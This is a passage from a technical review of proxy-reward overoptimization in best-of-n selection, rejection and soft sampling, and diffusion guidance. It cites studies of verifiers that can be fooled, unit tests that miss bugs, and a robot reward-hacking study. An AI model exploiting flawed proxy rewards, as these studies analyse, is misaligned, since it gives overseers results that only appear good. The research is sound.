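The verifier may have been easier to fool for two reasons. Its training labels depended only on the final answer, so solutions that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. It also seems to have relied partly on coarse rules of thumb. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well with a large solver, and took this as a sign that verifiers may often use such rules instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

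The top-ranked solutions can also vote on the final answer. In the experiments, letting only the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 solutions, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. Voting helps because one wrong solution with a very high score can no longer decide the answer alone. Larger samples contain more of these solutions, so more voters are needed to outvote them.

### Unit tests set a ceiling

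The usual check for programming problems is a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A system can generate solutions until one passes. This is like best-of-n with only two possible scores, except that it returns nothing if every solution fails.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the tests miss some bugs. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+, an extended version. One problem was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

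Suppose that each attempt at a problem has probability a of being correct and probability f of being wrong but passing the tests, and that correct solutions always pass. The probability of having returned a correct solution after at most K attempts is

a/(a + f) × [1 − (1 − a − f)ᴷ]

The second factor is the probability that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as K grows, so accuracy rises towards a ceiling of a/(a + f), the share of passing solutions that are correct. This share doesn't depend on K, so imperfect tests limit accuracy but don't make it fall with more attempts.

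The accuracy ceiling can still be low. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed. Even with unlimited attempts, several weak models would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. They also found that the wrong solutions that passed were worse in other ways, such as following naming conventions less often.

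### When wrong answers have a cost

A fall appears once returning a wrong solution is worse than returning nothing. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. A quarter of wrong solutions pass the tests. A correct solution is worth 1, returning nothing is worth 0, and a wrong solution has some cost. Direct calculation gives these average values:

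| Maximum attempts | Wrong solution costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

If wrong solutions carry no penalty, more attempts always help. The best number of attempts is two when the penalty equals the value of a correct solution, and one when the penalty is twice that value.

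The fall comes entirely from mixing easy and hard problems. The program usually solves an easy problem in one or two attempts, so most of the later attempts go to hard problems, where 63% of passing solutions are wrong. On problems of a single difficulty, the average value would either rise steadily or fall steadily as more attempts were allowed. Someone who could recognize the hard problems would do best to skip them and allow unlimited attempts on the easy ones.

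Results on real data were similar. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem with four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When they set the harm from a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four models. When the harm was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. When it was lower, the best limit varied a lot between models, and they could not explain why. They also have no evidence about how large the harm is in practice. It could be very large for code that handles security, and may be close to zero for a draft that a programmer will review anyway.

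### Choosing a robot's actions

Best-of-n also works for robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of movements. In a study of reward hacking in these models, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one of them, π0.5, propose up to 75 sequences at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a formula scored it, giving equal weight to safety and task progress. The simulated robot carried out the first five steps of the top-scoring sequence, and the process repeated.

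The experiment used 60 tasks from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which the robot has to handle objects without breaking safety rules, such as not touching a nearby human hand. To make the scorer imperfect, the researchers added one of three errors to the predictions: about 10 centimetres of random noise in predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. The robot's actual movements were unaffected. Each task had ten runs per setting.

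With accurate predictions, choosing among 75 sequences instead of taking the first raised the rate of safe completion (finishing the task without breaking a rule) from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With imperfect predictions, averaged over the three errors, safe completion still rose to 47.0% and violations still fell to 9.1%. Imperfect predictions therefore removed almost half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

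Khattar and colleagues found that safe completion fell with more candidates in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near a human, where the predictions exaggerated the arm's response, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Safe completion fell similarly in a larger set of runs, from 77% to 64%. In the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks, with noisy object positions, it fell from 32% with 30 candidates to 20% with 75, while the average proxy reward of the selected sequences rose.

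These falls are weaker evidence than the overall averages. Khattar and colleagues picked the groups after seeing the results, and most groups had only 50 runs per setting, so the fall from 32% to 20% is a difference of six runs. In the tasks near a human, the average proxy reward also fell as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, so the result doesn't fit the usual definition of overoptimization.

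The individual choices are better evidence. For the runs with noisy object positions, Khattar and colleagues took saved sets of 75 candidate actions and compared the choices the robot would have made from only the first 5, 10, 30 or 50. They removed every candidate with a predicted violation and selected the remaining one with the most progress. The number of selected actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A safety filter can't prevent this if it relies on the same faulty predictions.

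They also tried soft best-of-n with 75 candidates, at four levels of randomness. The table shows the level they highlight for each error:

| Prediction error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

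The improvements are promising but uncertain. Each rate comes from 600 runs and has a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points, and the table shows the better results from several settings tried on the same tasks. Two of the soft results have higher safe completion than best-of-75 with accurate predictions. This may be due to chance, or because the score covers only the next five steps and so is an imperfect proxy even when the predictions are accurate. The best level of randomness differed between errors, and the most random setting lost most of the benefit of selection when the error was in the arm's response.

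### Results without a fall

Several recent experiments found no fall as n increased. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced eight reward models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on 26 million carefully filtered comparisons. On five tasks with checkable answers, best-of-n accuracy kept rising over the tested range for every model on every task, except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a set of difficult science questions. The 0.6-billion-parameter model kept improving on the same questions, so size alone doesn't explain the exception.

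Better training data is a plausible reason for the good results. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to an early version of the training data did not improve the models, while adding filtered ones kept improving them. The resulting models were also much less sensitive to style. On the hardest part of a test that pairs good content with unhelpful style cues, the main 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 86.5% of cases, compared with 54.0% for an older 70-billion-parameter model. A reward model that makes fewer errors of this kind is less likely to rank a wrong answer first.

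Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used no separate reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then checked each solution 50 times, and the average verdict became its score. When several solutions had nearly the same score, the model compared them in pairs. The number of correct answers rose on all four sets of problems:

| Problems | One solution | Most common of 200 answers | Best of 200 by self-checking |
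|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

These figures come from single runs, and there were only 15 competition problems, but accuracy was still rising at 200 solutions. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with more candidates on problems where at least one candidate was correct, so the model's selection became more reliable even though there were more wrong solutions to reject. They explain that larger samples are more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly written, which is easier to verify.

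On one AIME problem, only 1 of the 200 solutions was correct, and 124 shared the same wrong answer. The correct solution scored 0.98, while those 124 averaged 0.36. In Yano and colleagues' terms, the correct solution outscored the highest-scoring wrong one. Checking each solution 50 times probably also helped, because averaging removes much of the random error in a single check, though it doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

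The number of candidates also matters, because an experiment can stop before its curve reaches the peak. Difficulty matters too, because a model makes few errors on easy problems. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, a sample of 1,000 solutions contains only about ten wrong ones, and a very misleading one is unlikely. Selection can't help much on such problems either, and the curves for GPT-4o were almost flat in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments.

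A result without a fall is therefore favorable evidence only for that scorer, on that kind of problem, up to the largest n tested. The table below lists the main results. Each peak is the best value among those tested, and the size of each fall depends partly on the largest n the experiment included.

| Source | Task | Scorer | Peak n | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Following instructions | Proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Differs by proxy, at d = α/(2β) | β(d − α/(2β))² below the peak |
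| Cobbe and colleagues | GSM8K | Trained verifier | 400 | Shown only as a graph |
| Stroebl and colleagues | HumanEval, wrong answers cost nothing | Unit tests | No peak | None, but accuracy has a ceiling |
| Stroebl and colleagues | HumanEval, wrong answers cost 4 | Unit tests | 5 or fewer | Shown only as a graph |
| Khattar and colleagues | Hardest robot tasks near a human | Simulator with an over-responsive arm | Below 75 | 12 points from 30 to 75 |
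| Khattar and colleagues | All 60 robot tasks | Simulators with errors | Not established | 75 candidates still better than one |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Five tasks with checkable answers | Reward models trained on filtered data | None found, with one exception | None, with one exception |
| Zhao and colleagues | Maths and reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Pro checking its own answers | None found up to 200 | None |

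## Rejection sampling and softened selection

The number of candidates is a coarse setting. Best-of-1 applies no optimization pressure and best-of-2 moves the outputs by 0.19 nats, with no setting in between. Best-of-n also always returns the top-scoring candidate, even if its score is suspiciously high. Several other methods use the same reference policy and proxy reward but offer finer control.

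### The exponentially reweighted policy

Most of these methods approximate the same ideal. It multiplies the reference policy's probability p(y) for each output by an exponential of its proxy reward r(y):

π(y) = p(y) × exp(λ r(y)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the average of exp(λr) over the reference policy's outputs, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimization pressure is set by λ, and λ = 0 leaves the reference policy unchanged. At λ = 1, each extra point of proxy reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7.

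No other policy has a higher average proxy reward at the same KL divergence. For any policy q, the definition of KL divergence gives

λ × E_q[r] − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖π)

The last term is zero when q is the reweighted policy and reduces the total otherwise. The reweighted policy therefore maximizes the left-hand side, so no policy with the same KL divergence from p has a higher average proxy reward. Khalaf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the same policy.

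The policy is ideal only for the proxy reward. Its derivation doesn't involve the true reward, so the policy can overoptimize like any other.

### Why a model cannot write from it directly

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To follow the reweighted policy, it would have to multiply each next token's usual probability by the average of exp(λr) over all complete answers that could follow from that token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible continuations.

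Scoring a partial answer cannot replace scoring the complete one. Suppose half of a model's answers open with "Yes" and always score 1. The other half open with "No", and one in ten of these scores 4 while the rest score 0. Answers that open with "No" average only 0.4, but at λ = 1 the reweighted policy produces them 70% of the time, because a score of 4 has a weight of about 55.

Exact sampling is possible when there are few possible answers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, did it for multiple-choice questions about images, where the model chose a letter from A to E. Exact sampling would also be easy if tokens were independent and the reward were an average of separate token scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses that case, while acknowledging that real language models don't fit it.

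For longer answers, a second model can learn to estimate the missing average for each partial answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls this average a value function and describes how a sampler could use it to accept or reject one token or chunk of tokens at a time. The estimates add their own errors to the reward model's.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling works with complete outputs and needs no such estimates:

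1. Draw an output y from the reference policy and score it.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below exp(λ(r(y) − B)), where B is the highest possible proxy reward, return y. Otherwise, discard y and start again.

With λ = 1 and B = 4, the sampler accepts an output with a reward of 1 about 5% of the time, an output with a reward of 2 about 14% of the time, and an output with a reward of 4 every time. The chance of drawing and accepting y on a given attempt is proportional to p(y) × exp(λr(y)), so the accepted outputs follow the reweighted policy exactly.

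The average number of draws is exp(λB)/Z, the maximum weight divided by the average weight. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) omits Z and gives the number of draws as exp(λB). If the proxy reward is the proxy percentile, which is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, then at λ = 27 the sampler needs about 27 draws, while the formula without Z gives more than 500 billion.

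The highest possible score of a learned reward model is usually unknown, so B has to be estimated. If B is 2 points too high and λ = 1, the sampler needs about 7 times as many draws. If B is too low, the sampler accepts every output that scores above it, so the highest scorers appear less often than they should. Sampling is then no longer exact, but the results may be no worse if the highest scores are also the least reliable. *Cascade Reward Sampling* describes a practical variant of this approach, called quasi-rejection sampling.

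*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies the same procedure to diffusion models, accepting each noise-removal step with probability exp(v − B), where v estimates how good the final output will be. If B is too high, the sampler wastes draws at every step.

### Accepting everything above a threshold

A simpler rule is to draw outputs until one has a proxy reward above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is at the 90th percentile, one draw in ten passes, so the sampler needs 10 draws on average. Each acceptable output becomes ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the KL divergence from that distribution is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The accepted outputs are spread evenly between the 90th and 100th percentiles, so their mean proxy percentile is 95.

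Best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence with about 26 candidates, at a mean proxy percentile of 26/27, or 0.963. The table also includes exponential reweighting of the proxy percentile, done by rejection sampling.

| Method, at about 2.3 nats | Average draws | Mean proxy percentile | Share of outputs from the top 1% | Largest increase in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the top 10% | 10 | 0.950 | 10% | 10 times |
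| Best-of-26 | 26 | 0.963 | 23% | 26 times |
| Exponential reweighting, λ = 27 | 27 | 0.963 | 24% | 27 times |

The first two rows show the trade-off between computation and KL divergence that Beirami and colleagues described. The threshold sampler also depends much less on the very top of the ranking, which helps if the highest scores are misleading. Suppose one output in 1,000 is disastrous. In the worst case, where the reward model ranks all of these outputs at the top, the threshold sampler returns one 1% of the time and best-of-26 returns one about 2.6% of the time.

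Limiting optimization by choosing at random among the top-scoring options is an older idea. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called a system that does this a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the concern that a system maximizing a measure of success could do great harm in ways the measure ignores. Its example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

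One practical drawback of a threshold is that the number of draws varies. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, about one prompt in 100 needs more than 44 draws. A fixed score threshold also optimizes harder on some prompts than on others. If 30% of a prompt's outputs pass, the KL divergence is 1.2 nats, but if only one in 10,000 passes, it is 9.2 nats. Setting the threshold by percentile avoids this difference, but requires enough draws for each prompt to estimate its score distribution.

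### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance. It draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability

exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λrₙ))

Here λ is 1 divided by the selection temperature. (*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses the letter λ for the temperature itself.) For three candidates with scores of 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are:

| λ | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 4 |
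|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, with λ fixed, the KL divergence between the distribution of selected outputs and the exponentially reweighted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The number of candidates needed for a close match depends on λ and on how the scores are distributed. For λ = 27 and rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's general guarantee requires more than a trillion candidates to bring the divergence down to 0.1 nats. If the scores are percentiles, its more detailed bound requires only about 120.

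The same paper has an example in which best-of-n is far from ideal. A model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.82. By direct calculation, best-of-5 has an average reward of 0.28 at a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. The reweighted policy reaches 0.37 at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n selects by the order of the scores, regardless of the gaps between them, so much of best-of-5's KL divergence comes from replacing the worst output with the middle one, which is only slightly better.

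Sensitivity to the size of the scores is a weakness when the scores are wrong. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 20 points to a bad fourth candidate. Even at λ = 0.25, soft best-of-n would pick it 96% of the time. Converting scores to percentiles limits this, because no candidate can then be more than exp(λ) times as likely as another. Khalaf and colleagues use percentiles, as does *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026). However, the percentiles have to be estimated, and Aminian and colleagues drew 256 answers per prompt to do so.

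Drawing many candidates from a large model takes a lot of compute, so *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) draws them from a small model instead. It multiplies each candidate's selection weight by the ratio of the large model's probability for that answer to the small model's. With enough candidates, the selected answers approximate samples from the reweighted large model.

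### Two limits on the pressure

Soft best-of-n can only choose among the n candidates it has drawn, so it can't apply more optimization pressure than ordinary best-of-n, however high λ is. With 4 candidates, the mean proxy percentile can't rise above 0.80, while the ideal policy at λ = 27 reaches 0.963.

Aminian and colleagues derive an upper bound on the KL divergence that includes both settings, for rewards between 0 and 1:

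KL ≤ log(n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−λ)))

The bound is zero at λ = 0 and approaches log n as λ grows, but it is loose in between. With 10 candidates and λ = 1, it is 0.84 nats, while the actual KL divergence for percentile scores is about 0.03. Aminian and colleagues mistakenly write that the gap vanishes at very large λ. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so a gap of at least (n − 1)/n remains, which is nearly 1 nat when n is large.

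A fixed λ also limits how much optimization pressure extra candidates can add. With percentile scores and λ = 2, the KL divergence stays below 0.16 nats and the mean proxy percentile below 0.66, even with 1,000 candidates. Ordinary best-of-1,000 reaches 5.9 nats. Soft best-of-n is therefore useful when something other than quality determines the number of candidates, for example when a system has already generated them.

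### When softening beats taking the top score

Aminian and colleagues compare soft and ordinary best-of-n through their regret, which is how far the expected true reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that the regret of soft best-of-n is at most

√ε × (√Cₚ + √Cₜ) + √(2 log(1 + (Cₚ − 1)/n)) + (log Cₜ)/λ

Cₚ is 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy produces an output with the highest possible proxy reward, and Cₜ is the same quantity for the true reward. ε measures the reward model's squared error, and at λ = 0 it is the ordinary average. As λ grows, large errors get more weight, and ε approaches the largest squared error. Lowering λ therefore reduces the first term but increases the last. Ordinary best-of-n corresponds to unlimited λ, which removes the last term but makes the first as large as possible. Softened selection has a smaller bound than best-of-n when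 it reduces the first term by more than it increases the last.

This compares upper bounds on regret, not regret itself, and in the paper's own example the bounds are too loose to be useful. The rewards are 0 or 1, so regret can't exceed 1. The reference policy produces a top answer 5% of the time, and n is 256. When the reward model errs 5% of the time, the bound is about 9.3 for best-of-n and 5.2 for soft best-of-n at the best λ. Minimizing the bound is also a poor way to choose λ. It gives 1.9 for the reward model that errs 5% of the time and 4.1 for one that errs half the time, even though the second model's scores are no better than coin flips and should get no weight.

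Their experiment is more useful evidence. Olmo-2 1B, a small open-weight language model, answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and GPT-4o rated how harmless the answers were. With a strong reward model, the plotted scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. With a weak one, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. But all the plotted scores for the weak reward model lay between about 0.48 and 0.52, so there was little to gain at any setting. The judge's instructions defined scores of 0, 1 and 2 but called for 1, 2 or 3, which may have added noise. A rejection sampler with a chi-squared penalty performed about as well as soft best-of-n.

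Khalaf and colleagues tested a case where only the highest scores are misleading. They used a language model to write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, then reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring 5%. With the best λ, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates.

That comparison uses the same n for both methods. Best-of-n can also be run with fewer candidates, which has almost the same effect as softening when scores are percentiles. Soft best-of-n with λ = 10 and very many candidates has a mean proxy percentile of 0.90 and a KL divergence of 1.30 nats. Best-of-9 has the same mean and a KL divergence of 1.31 nats, and it needs only nine draws.

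There is also some evidence that improving the score helps more than choosing less strictly. Wang and colleagues extended soft best-of-n to combine scores from four language models, with weights tuned on 200 GSM8K problems with known answers. On the remaining problems, always taking the candidate with the highest combined score worked better than picking at random in proportion to the weights, except with the strongest language model, where all the methods came within a few percentage points of one another.

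### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates. The average number of candidates is μ + 1, and μ can be any positive number. With μ = 0.5, for example, the KL divergence is about 0.03 nats, which is between the values for ordinary best-of-n with one candidate and with two.

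The random number of candidates produces something close to exponential reweighting. The first candidate falls below proxy percentile u with probability u. All the additional ones do so with probability exp(−μ(1 − u)), after averaging over the Poisson distribution. Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density of the selected percentile:

(1 + μu) × exp(−μ(1 − u))

The second factor has exactly the form of the ideal policy, and the first changes slowly by comparison. For uniformly distributed rewards, Khalaf and colleagues found that best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the ideal policy to reach the same average proxy reward. Direct calculation gives a difference below 0.001 nats.

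Ordinary best-of-n is also close to the ideal under this assumption. The gap is largest at n = 3, where it is about 0.02 nats. The main benefit of best-of-Poisson is therefore that its parameter is continuous. Both methods use only the order of the scores, so the result doesn't carry over to an ideal policy based on raw scores, as the example with three outputs shows.

### A finer setting still needs a value

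The earlier example of correct and incorrect answers shows that even the ideal policy needs a stopping point. The two groups were equally common, with mean scores of 1.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. *Sample, Don't Search* derives what exponential reweighting does to a mixture of two normal distributions. Each group's mean rises by λ times its variance, its spread stays the same, and the groups' shares change. In this example, the odds that an answer is correct become exp(1.5λ − 0.625λ²):

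| λ | Average proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 2.70 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 3.88 | 0.62 |
| 2.4 | 4.65 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 6.20 | 0.25 |

Accuracy peaks at λ = 1.2, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. The peak is below the 0.76 that best-of-n reached with about 10 candidates. Reweighting the raw scores leaves them widely spread, so it returns more answers with extremely high scores, which are usually incorrect. Best-of-10 returns more answers in the middle of the high range, where they are most likely to be correct.

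The best λ depends on how correct and incorrect answers differ, which can't be determined from the proxy rewards alone. Khalaf and colleagues used true-reward scores to find the best λ in their experiments with trained reward models. A well-chosen λ avoided the fall in true reward, but the best value was zero where the proxy consistently disagreed with the true reward. In the robot experiment, the best level of randomness also depended on which error the simulator had.

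## Guidance scale and noise search in image generators

The guidance scale in image generators is their version of λ, the setting that controls the pressure in exponential reweighting. Every large image generator relies on it, according to *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024). A moderate scale makes images crisper and closer to the prompt, but a very high one makes them look alike and oversaturates their colours.

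### How guidance works

A diffusion model starts from an image of random noise. A neural network estimates which part of the image is noise, and the sampler removes a little of it. Repeating this step dozens of times produces a finished image. The early steps settle the overall composition, and the later steps fill in the fine details. Some samplers are deterministic, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the image. Others add a little fresh noise at every step. The reference policy here is the sampler with a prompt but without guidance.

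Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual form of guidance. They trained one network to predict noise both with and without a prompt, by hiding the prompt from a random share of the training examples. (Their prompts were class labels such as "malamute".) At each step, the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

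At a guidance scale of w = 0, there is no guidance. Above 0, the sampler goes past its ordinary prediction for the prompt, further from what it would predict without a prompt. Many papers and programs use a formula in which 1 means no guidance, so their scale of 7.5 is w = 6.5 here. All scales below are values of w.

Removing the predicted noise moves an image towards more probable images. The difference between the two predictions therefore gives the direction in which the image becomes more probable with the prompt than without it. In other words, guidance raises the quantity

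r(x) = log(p(x | prompt) / p(x))

By Bayes' rule, this is the log probability that image x belongs to this prompt, plus a constant that is the same for every image. It acts as a proxy reward for matching the prompt, although nobody trained a reward model. The corresponding target is

p(x | prompt) × exp(w r(x)) / Z

which is the exponentially reweighted policy with w in place of λ. The match is only approximate, because a network's predictions contain errors. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two learned predictions may not be the gradient of any classifier at all.

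### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image is a single number x. Images that fit the prompt are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, and all images together are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. The implicit reward is then x − x²/4 plus a constant, which is highest at x = 2. The target is also normal, with mean 2(1 + w)/(2 + w) and variance 2/(2 + w). The last two columns show what a deterministic sampler produces if it takes very many small steps.

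| Scale w | Target mean | Target variance | Sampler mean | Sampler variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 2.32 | 0.001 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

As w grows, the target shrinks to the single point x = 2. This is the image that most strongly indicates this prompt over any other, but it isn't typical, since 84% of images for the prompt lie below it. Strong guidance therefore produces the same exaggerated version of the user's request every time.

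*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that, with guidance, neither of the two standard samplers, deterministic DDIM and randomized DDPM, draws from the target distribution. The paper shows that guidance amounts to alternating between removing noise and sharpening the distribution.

In the example, the deterministic sampler overshoots. At w = 3 its average output is 2.22, past the point where even the implicit reward is highest. This happens because the sampler combines noisy versions of the two distributions, and the combination differs from a noisy version of the target. With w = 1 and added noise of variance 1, the combination has a mean of 1.5, while the noisy target's mean is still 1.33. A guidance scale therefore does not reliably measure how far the outputs have moved, even when the network's predictions are perfect.

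### The best scale depends on the measure

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images at each of many scales between 0 and 4 and judged them with two standard measures. Both use Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average and spread of image features between generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception score is high when the network can label each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. These are the results for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 128 × 128 pixels:

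| Scale w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID was best at w = 0.3 and slightly worse at w = 1 than without guidance. Inception score was still improving at w = 4, the highest scale tested. At 64 × 64 pixels, FID was best at w = 0.1 and Inception score was again best at w = 4.

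The Inception score is a poor choice of true reward here because it is so close to the proxy. Both guidance and the score favour images whose label is easy to identify. Ho and Salimans make the same point about classifier guidance, an earlier method. FID is more independent of the proxy, since it also worsens when images are too similar to one another or too unlike real ones.

With a perfect model, any guidance would make FID worse, because the unguided images would already match the real ones. Small amounts may help because actual models are imperfect. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example, real images for the prompt have a variance of 0.8, while the model has learned a variance of 1. The Fréchet distance in one dimension is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The reweighted target is then closest to the real images at w of about 0.09,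 because a little guidance removes some of the extra spread, but more guidance moves the mean too far.

Someone who wants one good picture may not care about variety. *Beyond and Free from Diffusion* (Hsu, Kao and Balestriero, 2025) measured quality and variety separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Quality was measured by precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

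| Scale w | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 23.8 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 32.6 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Most of the damage at w = 6 is lost variety, but at w = 12 the individual images are clearly worse too. Hsu and colleagues also trained a generator that learns guidance directly and makes an image in one step. Its precision rose from 0.69 to 0.80 over the same range of scales, while its recall fell from 0.57 to 0.28. This suggests that the usual sampler causes some of the loss of quality, perhaps by overshooting, while the loss of variety comes with guidance itself. However, the paper reports identical precision and recall for the usual sampler on a second dataset, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

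The low guidance scales that work best for ImageNet don't apply to text prompts. Two widely used text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, have default scales of 6.5 and 4. In an experiment on prompts from a collection of captioned photographs, SDXL's default lowered FID from 62 without guidance to 31. The best scale has to be measured again for each model and kind of prompt.

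### Guiding only at middle noise levels

Image generators conventionally use the same guidance scale at every step, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found to be a bad choice. At the start, when the image is mostly noise, guidance pushes all images for a prompt towards a few standard compositions. In the middle steps, it produces the clear features that users want, and near the end it has very little effect.

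A one-dimensional example, in which images for the prompt form two separate clusters, illustrates the early harm. Even with exact noise predictions, guidance at w = 5 made the sampler miss one cluster almost entirely. Turning guidance off in the early steps restored the missing cluster.

They then tested the idea on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, searching over the guidance scale and the noise levels at which guidance starts and stops. EDM2 and DiT are families of diffusion models.

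| Model | Best FID, guided throughout | Scale w | Best FID, guided in the middle | Scale w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2, small | 2.23 | 0.4 | 1.68 | 1.1 |
| EDM2, largest | 1.81 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 1.5 |

The largest model did best with guidance in only 6 of its 32 steps. In all three cases, limiting guidance to the middle steps improved the best result, which came at a higher guidance scale than before. FID also became much less sensitive to the exact scale, so a rough choice of scale does less harm. The gain came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision.

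The best scale still depended on the measure. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the same distance with features from DINOv2, a newer image network, instead of Inception's, the best scale for the largest model rose from 0.2 to 0.7 with guidance throughout, and from 1.0 to 1.9 with guidance in the middle.

Finding the best range of steps doesn't require testing every combination. The suggested method is to find the upper noise limit first and the lower one afterwards, because the lower limit has only a weak effect, and to use 5,000 images instead of 50,000 for a first FID estimate. Fading guidance in and out was no better than switching it on and off.

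### A different scale for each prompt

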